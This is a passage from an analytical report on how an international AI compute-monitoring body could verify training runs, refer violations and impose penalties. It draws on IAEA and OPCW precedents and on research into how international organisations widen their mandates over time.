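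In the Uppsala data, institutions also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as support for an AI inspectorate that would monitor continuously from a distance and send people mainly to investigate anomalies. The ratio does not show that remote monitoring works better, and a few large bodies with permanent equipment, such as the nuclear agency's cameras and seals, may account for much of it. But the design suits data centres, because a training run can finish between two visits and a sensor with a fixed output reveals less of the host's secrets than a person walking around.

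The dataset gives weaker precedents for finding hidden sites, which a monitor would do mainly through its members' national technical means. Some treaties forbid states to interfere with these intelligence tools or to conceal things from them. All ten non-interference clauses and all seven concealment bans in the dataset come from bilateral agreements, so such a rule would be new in an AI treaty with more than two parties. It might, for example, forbid a state to disguise the cooling equipment of a large data centre.

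Staffing also puts secrets at risk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the nuclear and chemical bodies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who develop frontier AI. The chemical body also limits its staff to seven years' service. Inspectors at an AI body with the same rules would learn the practices of several competing laboratories and then have to find other work, quite possibly at one of them.

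### The inspection that nobody demands

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest right of access in any major arms treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No member appears to have ever done so. The convention's first review conference asked the inspectors in 2003 to stay ready for such an inspection, and they were still reporting on their preparations in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

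Recent cases make it hard to believe that the power goes unused only because it deters violations, though deterrence may be part of the reason. The United States has concluded that chemical weapons were used in Sudan's civil war, and in The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026), former inspectors said the evidence looked consistent with a weapons programme. Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau asked Sudan for clarification, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Clarification is a milder step under the same article of the convention. In late November 2026 the case was still at that stage, and the OPCW's director-general was waiting for Sudan to investigate itself, according to *OIAC* (2026) from SUNA, Sudan's state news agency. She said that no state had given her staff detailed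 evidence.

Russia, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, also chose a less confrontational route. In July 2025 it asked for technical assistance under a different article, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

Inspectors have reached undeclared sites in Syria with the government's help. They postponed a visit to one military base in 2025 because it was unsafe, and went in January 2026 after Syria supplied the information they needed (OPCW, 2026). In May they reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions at other sites, again with the government's support (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). This government had overthrown the one that built the arsenal, so it had little reason to hide the weapons.

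Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not invoke challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. They propose that an anomaly in the compute data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would suit a treaty between two great powers, where each demand for an inspection is likely to provoke one in return. But states would then argue over where to set the threshold instead. If it is too sensitive, faulty sensors will cause frequent, needless inspections of laboratories, and if operators know the exact threshold, they can stay just below it.

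### When the data find a second use

Access also affects how long a mandate stays narrow. UNSCOM's written task remained disarmament while American intelligence used its visits for other purposes. A compute monitor's data would have many possible uses besides checking the size of training runs. A list of chips and their addresses could help the United States enforce its export controls, or help either country's armed forces choose targets. A trade ministry could learn from records of chip use which of its companies were falling behind.

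A government that secretly copies such data abuses the monitor without changing what the monitor does. The mandate widens when the monitor's own staff begin to provide information for the second use. For example, a member might ask them which foreign companies rent chips at a certain site, and they might find it easier to answer than to refuse. If they answered every such request, the body would in practice become an export-control agency without a treaty amendment or a vote.

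The risk grows with time, because better analysis tools will reveal more from the monitor's archive. Daley argues that a state deciding what data to hand over has to consider what a rival could infer from it with future systems. Deleting the data early would reduce this risk, but the monitor also needs old records to find a run it missed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips lasts about 290 days, so records deleted after three months would never show all of it. Network taps would ease the conflict, because the monitor's archive would hold only hashes.

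A host that discovers a second use for the inspections is likely to respond as Iraq did, by first denying access to its most sensitive sites. The monitor would then lose the access it needs for its original task because of work its members never formally assigned it.

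## From a finding to a consequence

International inspectors who find a violation can almost never punish it. They report to a board of member governments, the board judges whether the state has broken its agreement, and other bodies or individual governments decide on a penalty. This division makes states more willing to admit inspectors, because the inspectors cannot impose sanctions themselves. It also lets governments choose when to confront each other. The monitoring body passes its finding to those who can act on it through a formal step called referral.

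A compute monitor would need a similar connection. If its staff found 30,000 chip-days of unexplained work at a Chinese or American data centre, roughly enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, someone would have to decide whether it was a hidden training run and what to do about it.

### The nuclear agency's route

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks down the nuclear procedure in Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute into steps. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board agrees, it makes a formal finding of non-compliance, calls on the state to correct the problem at once, and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can do this in one resolution or several.

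The Security Council then decides whether to act. A binding decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it.

Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, takes it to mean a breach serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement. He also explains that, because inspectors will probably never find an actual bomb, the drafters of the standard inspection agreement provided that the Board may report a state when the agency cannot confirm that all its nuclear material is still in peaceful use. A state therefore cannot escape referral just by blocking inspectors from finding proof.

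A compute monitor would need this rule even more, because a hidden training run leaves the chips where they were. If the treaty required proof of a run above the threshold, an operator could avoid a finding by destroying the logs. But the members would have to set a limit on unexplained chip time. Power readings cannot rule out some hidden work even at a compliant site, so without a limit the monitor could report almost every large data centre.

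The IAEA can impose a few penalties of its own. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and the members can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. The agency provides this assistance as part of its other task, promoting nuclear energy. A single-purpose compute monitor would have no such aid to withdraw, though it could stop giving a violator information about other members' training runs.

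By Carlson's count, the IAEA had reported six states by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None of them had a veto. The three most contested cases produced four referrals:

| Case | Referral | Board vote (for, against, abstaining) | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | 28–2–4 | A call to comply in May 1993; sanctions only in 2006, after a nuclear test |
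| Iran | 4 February 2006 | 27–3–5 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 9 June 2011 | 17–6–11 | None |
| Iran | 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | A meeting on 27 October, whose legality Russia disputed |

### North Korea and Syria

In the early 1990s the IAEA's measurements suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the Director General demanded a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits, and North Korea refused again. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case the same day, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. In its resolution, reproduced in an IAEA report, the Board also relied on the agency's inability to verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material.

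Forty days later, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China, which had voted against the referral, abstained. North Korea had meanwhile given notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it suspended the notice in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* recounts that in May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. On 10 June the Board found that North Korea was widening its non-compliance, and suspended all technical aid except medical projects. North Korea quit the agency three days later.

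A deal with the United States that October achieved more than the referral had, as North Korea froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. It collapsed in 2002, and North Korea withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the programme five days after the test, thirteen years after the referral and too late to prevent what the inspectors had warned about.

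Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria in September 2007, before the IAEA had investigated it. The United States told the agency only the following April that it believed the building had been a nuclear reactor. Syria had cleared the site by the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, and it refused to let them return. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Its Board referred the case to the Security Council with only 17 of 35 votes in favor. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action.

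The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 did more to give inspectors access than the referral had. The case reopened, and in September 2025 the IAEA was preparing another visit to Dair Alzour and trying to settle the remaining questions about Syria's nuclear past.

### Iran from sanctions to lost access

Iran's first referral did lead to penalties. Russia and China voted for it in 2006, and the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then passed several sanctions resolutions when Iran did not comply. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, describes how those sanctions led to negotiations and the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions.

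The 2015 deal contained an unusual way round the veto, known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member's veto would help bring them back. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and six sanctions resolutions returned, as the British ambassador Corinne Kitsell told the IAEA Board that November (Kitsell (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*).

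By then Iran was keeping inspectors out. On 12 June 2025 the Board had found it in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran objected that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, and cited safety concerns.

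The Board then waited fifteen months before referring the finding. Article XII.C requires the Board to report non-compliance but sets no deadline. ABP Live's opinion piece *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three postponements, in September 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. The United States and Israel meanwhile went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that Grossi, the agency's Director General, said a memorandum between Washington and Tehran that June required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. Renewed fighting soon undermined the memorandum.

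The Board finally voted for referral on 9 September, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and China said the decision had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any measures in the Security Council (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

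Russia and China had already stalled the sanctions that came back through snapback. They consider the snapback invalid and say that all the sanctions lapsed in October 2025, when the resolution behind the 2015 deal expired. The committee that should oversee the sanctions had not met once in the year since it was re-established, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed another year's mandate for the panel of experts that was supposed to investigate violations. Eleven members had voted for it (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026)). The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)), but it cannot overturn vetoes.

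Snapback could therefore restore the sanctions without a vote, but not make Russia and China enforce them. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but in practice each government follows its own reading of the law.

Grossi asked the Security Council for immediate access at its 27 October meeting (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In mid-November the agency reported that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site in recent months, and that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On 19 November the Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later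 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

Iran argues that the attacks caused its non-compliance and make safe access to the bombed sites impossible. An American diplomat replied that IAEA inspectors have worked throughout the war in Ukraine. The attacks help explain why Iran closed its sites, but they cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which came before them.

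### When governments know the facts and still disagree

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage points out that hardly anyone disputed the agency's main conclusions about Iran, and that Iran was bombed anyway. He likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks compute would be easier to monitor than nuclear material, but concludes that such a body could not settle what to do when a state refuses to follow the rules. Wasil reaches a similar conclusion. The IAEA inspects and evaluates evidence, but enforcement depends on what the major powers want, and that can change, as it did for the United States in 2018.

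The two Iranian referrals support this reading. In 2006 the permanent members agreed on sanctions although inspectors were still investigating Iran's undeclared work. In 2026 the Board had made a formal finding and Iran had refused inspectors access for more than a year, but Russia and China opposed even the referral. Better evidence would probably not have changed their votes.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem, in which the parties agree on the main facts but dispute a crucial detail. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and such a decision is much harder to verify than large-scale enrichment. He expects the same problem with AI. A monitor might follow the ten largest data centres fairly easily but struggle to learn whether a company had switched off an important safety feature. A single-purpose monitor would avoid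 some of these disputes because it would report only the size of a training run, but governments would still argue about the run's purpose.

The strikes on Iran also left governments knowing less about its uranium. Before them, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Afterwards it could say only that it believed more than 200 kilograms remained at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If one country attacked another's data centre after a monitor's report, the host would have an obvious reason to expel the inspectors, because they had supplied the location of its chips.

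The nuclear timetable would also be far too slow for AI. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could have completed fifteen such runs in a row between the Board's finding on Iran and the referral. Even the forty days the Security Council took in the case of North Korea would be too long to stop one. The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from a weapon so that diplomats had time to respond. Brundage contrasts this with AI, where he thinks a dangerous change might conceivably take hours or less.

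### What the AI proposals offer instead

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a country that violated the terms would lose advanced chip imports until it complied again. The agreement would need only a few participants, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would not need a Security Council vote.

This penalty works slowly, because the country keeps the chips it already has and can finish a forbidden run on them. Belfield acknowledges that it would also encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and research into training with less compute. If that research succeeded, the monitor's threshold would become less useful.

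The MIRI draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), relies on its parties to enforce it. A government that suspects another of a violation notifies that government, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the dispute continues, it goes to an Executive Council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes, so a majority could order more monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

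The draft also permits what it calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and attacking data centres with military force. They are meant as a last resort against the development of superintelligence, and can also be used against countries outside the treaty. A party may act on "credible evidence" without waiting for the Executive Council, which reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to treat a justified action as aggression. In an emergency, then, the attacking state would judge the evidence itself, and the monitor's main role would be to certify when the danger had passed.

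The withdrawal clause in the MIRI draft closes the route North Korea took out of the NPT. A state that leaves the NPT must give three months' notice, but it can keep its reactors. A state leaving the MIRI agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, within that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. A small country might comply with this under pressure, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China do so.

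In the later version by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council starts with only those two members. This makes it more plausible that they would join, but neither could then be outvoted on its own conduct.

Under the declare-and-monitor agreement proposed in War on the Rocks, the two governments would agree in advance on the consequences of a significant breach. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses a comparable idea, generic Security Council resolutions that would apply to any state found in non-compliance and leave other states unaffected. Governments would accept the penalty before they knew whose ally would face it. They would also need a clear definition of a breach, which the nuclear system lacks. A compute threshold might provide one, since exceeding a number is easier to define than diverting material for an unknown purpose.

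### Who could penalise the United States or China

Most of these penalties are least effective against the two countries that hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. They work best against the countries that matter least to the agreement.

| Penalty | Against most countries | Against China | Against the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council sanctions | Possible if no permanent member objects | China can veto them | The United States can veto them |
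| Loss of chip supply | Strong after a year or two | Limited, because export controls already withhold many advanced chips | Allied suppliers would have to act against their main partner |
| Order from a treaty council | Credible if major powers enforce it | Depends on China's consent | Depends on American consent |
| Sabotage or attack | Possible for several powers | Possible, with a risk of war | Possible, with a risk of war |
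| End of reciprocal declarations | Weak if the country has no large runs | The United States can do it alone | China can do it alone |

Under Belfield's plan, a violator would lose access to chips. This threat adds little for China, because existing controls already deny it many of them. Belfield presents the agreement as a way for China to regain access by proving compliance, which would be a real inducement, but China would first have to trust the United States and its allies to keep selling. Withholding chips from the United States would require Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea to punish a country on which most of them rely for their defence.

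The remaining penalty is reciprocity, which either power can apply to the other without anyone's permission. If China concealed a training run, the United States could stop declaring its own, and vice versa. Great powers have enforced arms treaties this way before. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia later announced that it would no longer observe the limits either. Reciprocity ended that treaty, and it would be a severe response to a single late declaration.

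The two governments could make reciprocity less drastic by agreeing on smaller steps. A late declaration might bring extra visits for six months. A government that failed to declare a run might have to switch off as many chips as the run had used, for as long as the run had lasted. If it refused, the other side could withhold its own declarations for the same period. Each step would penalize the violator and leave the monitor in place.

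### Whether the monitor should hold the penalties

The case for penalties follows from Coe and Vaynman's model of secret arming. A state that cheats risks losing S, its benefit from the agreement, but a register of training runs offers only a modest benefit, so it has little to lose. Suppose that a state caught in time also faces a penalty P, and that the chance of anyone imposing it is q. Leaving out discounting, the state has no reason to cheat if

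λS + τ(1 − λ)(S + qP) ≥ λG − k

In the earlier example, where the secret programme's chance of success (λ) was 0.3, inspectors had to catch 71% of violations. A penalty of 6 reduces this to 45% if it is certain to follow, and to 55% if there is only an even chance that anyone imposes it.

A penalty of 30 that has a one-in-ten chance of being imposed has the same effect as a penalty of 6 that has an even chance. Threats of war or worldwide sanctions may therefore deter a great power no better than a small penalty that its rival would probably impose. Stronger penalties can also make up for limited access. A host that refuses the inspections needed for 71% detection might accept those needed for 45%.

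But governments have more reason to control a body that controls penalties. In Belfield's plan, a finding of compliance gives access to the market for advanced chips. A supplier that wanted to block a sale for other reasons could press the agency to delay its finding or add a condition, perhaps on information security or military use. The agency would then be checking more than its original task required, and countries that needed chips would have little power to object.

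The UN's expert panels show how other governments may respond. A panel reports on who breaks sanctions, and its findings can implicate permanent members of the Security Council or their partners. Russia ended fourteen years of expert monitoring of the North Korea sanctions with a veto in March 2024, and the Iran panel ended the same way in 2026. The IAEA's mandate does not depend on a yearly Council vote, and it survived the dispute. The agency remained the main independent source on Iran's nuclear programme, even though it could no longer visit most of the sites that mattered.

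Separating findings from consequences only partly protected the IAEA. The agency does not impose sanctions, but Iran still accuses it of "politically influenced reporting" because other governments impose consequences based on its reports. A compute monitor would face the same accusation as soon as its findings harmed anyone's interests.

Two rivals would probably do better to put modest penalties in the treaty and have the governments carry them out. The monitor would report only whether the unexplained compute exceeded the agreed tolerance. A deadline would prevent a delay like the fifteen-month one seen with Iran. Under a rule modelled on snapback, the penalty would take effect unless both governments voted to stop it, so neither could protect itself by blocking a decision.

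If a number triggers the penalty, the political pressure moves to an earlier stage, where the accused government will dispute the measurements, the tolerance and the inspectors who applied them. Both sides would need to be able to repeat the calculation from the same records, and the treaty would need to allow a short period for technical objections before the penalty began.

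## Why international mandates widen, and how often

A treaty can limit a compute monitor to one task, but the monitor's work may still widen over time. Member states may add tasks, officials may look for new ones, and lawyers may interpret the treaty more broadly. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this widening and have begun to measure how often it happens.

### Four explanations

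The simplest explanation is that governments widen mandates themselves. They set up an organisation to solve one problem, see that it works, and give it a related problem because that is cheaper than founding another body. On this account, member governments would openly decide to widen a compute monitor's mandate, probably after a shock. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might lead them to vote that inspectors should test models as well as count operations. If they could not agree, the mandate would stay the same.

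*COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2021) compared how 75 organisations responded to the first wave of the pandemic. Those with more capable bureaucracies were more likely to use the crisis to expand their scope and policy instruments, and there was some evidence that organisations with broad purposes gained more than specialised ones. A small inspectorate would have less capacity to expand in this way.

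Principal-agent theory focuses more on the staff. The member states are the principals, and the organisation is the agent that acts for them. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back. They call independent action that the principal does not want "agency slack". It includes doing too little work (shirking) and steering policy towards the agent's own preferences (slippage). In many versions of the theory, officials want larger budgets, secure jobs and an organisation that still matters. If so, the staff of a compute monitor would propose new work when the old work began to seem unimportant, perhaps because few runs crossed the threshold or because governments had stopped reading the reports.

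Freedom to choose methods does not always give staff this kind of independence. Hawkins and colleagues cite the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could decide which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but whom the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressured to produce particular results.

Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, looked for the conditions that allow slack, meaning that staff escape the control of member states. They coded inspection reports on 16 UN institutions and found two combinations of conditions that were associated with it. Both included staffing rules that favoured the organisation over its members, such as competitive recruitment by the secretariat rather than officials on loan from governments. In the first combination, outside groups also had wide access to the organisation,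 while in the second, managers had delegated a lot of authority to subunits and the mandate was vague.

A precise mandate was therefore not enough to prevent slack. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), Heldt and colleagues' example of a precise mandate, still showed slack by the first route. A compute monitor could resemble the ITU, because it would need independent experts and would work closely with AI companies. The IAEA had a precise mandate, tight central management and staffing rules that favoured its members, and it did not count as a case of slack. Heldt and colleagues inferred slack indirectly, from members' reactions such as cutting the budget or setting up an oversight committee, but governments also cut budgets for other reasons.

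Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put less weight on self-interest. In their 1999 work, as Heldt and colleagues summarise it, professionals with similar training come to share a view of the world, judge their own success and stop listening to outside criticism. If a compute monitor hired mostly AI safety engineers, they might come to see testing models as part of doing the job properly, even if no government had asked for it or would pay for it. Officials who mainly wanted money would instead take on work that funders wanted. The Graduate Institute's *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics* describes a project that combines the two ideas. The project hypothesises that enterprising officials took UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the World Health Organization into bioethics by mobilising experts and interested groups.

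The legal scholar Guy Fiti Sinclair describes a fourth route, in which an organisation's powers grow through interpretation and practice while its treaty stays the same. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an example. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* cites a former senior leader of the Fund, who told Liu that people had changed what they counted as "macro-critical", meaning crucial to the wider economy, but that the mandate was the same. The Fund took up climate and gender on that basis. An Australian Treasury paper that Liu quotes observed that almost every aspect of an economy could qualify.

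A compute monitor's treaty would also contain terms that members could interpret more broadly over time. They could extend "training" in steps, from pre-training to any use of a model that improves the next one, and call each step an adjustment. If Sinclair's explanation is right, nobody could say exactly when the mandate widened.

### How often the formal task grows

The best data on formal mandates come from Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, who followed 76 organisations year by year from 1950 to 2010. They argue that states whose peoples have much in common in religion, culture or political system can form what they call a general-purpose organisation, leaving its purpose open and deciding later what to do together. The European Union, for example, aims for "an ever closer union", and an article of its treaty lets it take up problems its drafters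 did not foresee. States with little in common can, in their view, still cooperate through a task-specific organisation, if they specify one problem in advance.

The study classified each organisation by the wording of its founding documents, using a lexicon of terms that signal an open-ended purpose. It measured policy scope separately, using eight legal, financial and organisational indicators to decide each year which of 25 policy areas, such as health, energy, trade and military affairs, the organisation was responsible for. Because the classification depends only on the founding documents' wording, any difference in scope between organisations with open-ended purposes and the others is not true by definition.

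| | Task-specific | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy areas added per year, on average | 0.022 | 0.185 |
| Policy areas added since founding, on average | About 1 | 6.2 |
| New member states per year, on average | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| Member states, median | 110 | 10 |

At these rates a task-specific organisation takes on a new policy area about once in 45 years, and a general-purpose one about once in five and a half. If additions arrived at a steady rate *r*, the chance of at least one within *t* years would be

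1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

A task-specific body would have a 20% chance of formally widening its mandate within ten years and a 36% chance within twenty. For a general-purpose body, the chances would be 84% and 98%. In practice, additions to mandates probably come in bursts, so these figures give only a rough idea of the scale.

The regressions in Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019) test other explanations. Open-ended contracts and shared community both predicted a growing list of policies, as did a more democratic membership in some models, but dominance by one powerful member did not. The result for contracts is less secure, because only community remained statistically significant when Hooghe and colleagues treated scope as a simple count of policies and included both factors. *Discovering Cooperation* extends the argument from policies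 to powers. It hypothesises that organisations with open-ended contracts find new problems to work on, which creates demand for members to delegate more authority.

On this evidence, a compute monitor for the United States and China would probably stay narrow. The two countries differ in religion, culture, geography, political regime and legal tradition, the five things Hooghe and colleagues use to measure community, so they would have strong reason to write a tight contract. But it is hard to tell how much the contract itself would keep the body narrow. Hooghe and colleagues stress that founders anticipate the future when they choose a design. Governments that want a narrow body write a narrow treaty, and they may later keep the body narrow for the same reasons.

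The average is also weak evidence about any single security body. An average of about one new policy since founding could mean that nearly every task-specific organisation added one, or that a quarter of them added four and the rest none. *International authority*, by Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, lists the IAEA in the dataset but neither the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons nor the test-ban organisation. The dataset also includes bodies for coffee, whaling, post and international rail transport. Its smallest organisations have three members, so none has the two-party form that War on the Rocks describes.

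The 25 categories are also too broad to capture some of the changes that would matter most here. A monitor that moved from counting operations to judging models could stay in the same category, so its score would not change. By contrast, a coder would probably add development as a new category if the monitor began distributing computing power to poorer countries, and might add trade if it helped enforce export controls.

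Hooghe and colleagues expect a task-specific organisation to take on more policies only when its problem spills into new areas. Carrying letters causes little spillover, but the danger from AI might spread into new areas as compute needs fall. The rate of one new policy in 45 years is therefore more likely to be too low for a compute monitor than too high.

### How quickly the daily work changes

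An organisation can change what its staff do without changing its legal mandate. Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, measures such changes using job advertisements, which managers write to attract people who can do the work. The data cover 630,500 advertisements posted by 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Liu labelled 3,106 of them by hand and used these to train a language model to sort the rest into 27 topics. A job that covers agriculture, trade and development counts as a third of a job for each. Averaging across an organisation's advertisements gives each topic's share of its advertised work.

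Liu argues that officials are enterprising but mostly follow the interests of the major principal, the member state whose support matters most to the organisation. In the tests, Liu treats the member with the largest economy as the major principal. When a new global problem gives officials a chance to widen their organisation's mandate, they take it if the major principal cares about the problem. To find out which governments cared, Liu counted references to AI or climate in their speeches to the UN General Assembly.

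The main test is a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *α* + *β*(Treatedᵢ × Postₜ) + *γ*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

*Y* is the share of organisation *i*'s advertised work that concerns the new issue in quarter *t*. The terms *γ* and *δ* remove lasting differences between organisations and trends that affect all of them, *β* is the effect, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. If the share rose from 10% to 30% in the exposed organisations and from 5% to 8% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 17 percentage points. This estimate is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

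| Event | Organisations | Change in share of advertised work |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Major principal raised AI as a priority | Up 23.7 points on AI and telecommunications |
| | Major principal did not | No clear change |
| Paris climate process, 2015 | Major principal raised climate as a priority | Up 27.5 points on climate |
| | Major principal did not | No clear change |
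| Trump's election, November 2016 | Development bodies led by the United States | Down 26.1 points on climate |
| | All bodies led by the United States | Down 8.6 points, not statistically significant |

Liu also tested whether organisations took on the new work because governments paid for it. Records of earmarked contributions, which donors restrict to a particular purpose, cover 90 of the organisations. More earmarked climate money did not predict more climate work one, two or three years later. This suggests that officials often acted before governments did, although governments can also press an organisation without earmarking money.

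The motive emerges from the 14 interviews with staff who had experience of 11 organisations. A former senior IMF official said that the organisation expanded because it "always need[s] to be relevant". At the International Labour Organization, a senior leader thought the future lay in climate rather than labour issues. Officials can also go further than the governments they answer to want. In 2023, even under a US administration that favoured climate cooperation, a senior US Treasury official said that the IMF should not be expert on climate. In 2025, Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that such subjects were crowding out the Fund's main work.

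The complaint about crowding out has some support. Staff numbers at UN organisations grow by only about 3% a year, so a large shift in the work they advertise jobs for must partly displace other work. One interviewee said that new climate economists were blocking the hiring of traditional macroeconomists. At a body that monitors compute, model evaluators might take the posts of people who count chips.

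These effects are large, but the figures describe advertised jobs, and the existing staff changes more slowly. Suppose a monitor had 200 employees and hired 40 people a year. A shift of 24 percentage points in its advertisements would put the equivalent of about ten new recruits on the new subject that year, or 5% of the staff. Liu argues that the rest of the staff soon shifts too, because contracts in international organisations tend to be short.

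The AI result is the least useful for a compute monitor, despite its subject. Almost all of the 48 organisations whose major principal raised AI as a priority are European, and many are EU agencies. The EU was preparing its AI Act during the same period, so its agencies had other reasons to hire people with digital skills. Liu reports that the result holds when the European Commission is excluded, but that check still includes the other EU agencies. AI itself made up less than 0.2% of advertised work across all organisations, so most of the 23.7 points probably came from telecommunications and other digital work. A second test that dropped the comparison group gave immediate rises of between 11 and 28 points, depending on the period, with wide margins of error.

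The climate result has a different weakness, since its comparison group contains only four organisations. The bodies most like a compute monitor, the chemical weapons and test-ban inspectorates, appear in the AI test only in the comparison group, because Liu assumed that AI was too distant from their work to affect them. The test therefore cannot show how an inspectorate responds when its own subject changes. None of the interviewees came from an inspectorate either.

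### Reconciling the two records

The two studies measure different things, which is why one finds almost no widening in task-specific bodies over decades and the other finds big shifts within a year. The first measures formal scope, which *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations* defines as the set of issue areas in which an organisation is allowed to operate. The second measures operational scope, which is what the staff actually work on. UNESCO's formal responsibility for education, for example, has been constant since its founding, but the share of education in its job advertisements has fallen.

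| | Formal scope | Operational scope |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Treaties, budgets and official structures | Tasks in job advertisements |
| Who can change it | Member states | Senior managers, within the budget members approve |
| What the evidence misses | Work that nobody wrote into the rules | New work by existing staff, and legal powers that need no new hires |
| Example in a compute monitor | Members authorise inspectors to test models | The monitor advertises for model evaluators |

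In *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, Jetschke and Standaert used 236 treaties to study 98 regional organisations. They found that as these organisations took on more work, they spread their powers over more internal bodies. They acknowledge that treaties do not show who has influence from day to day.

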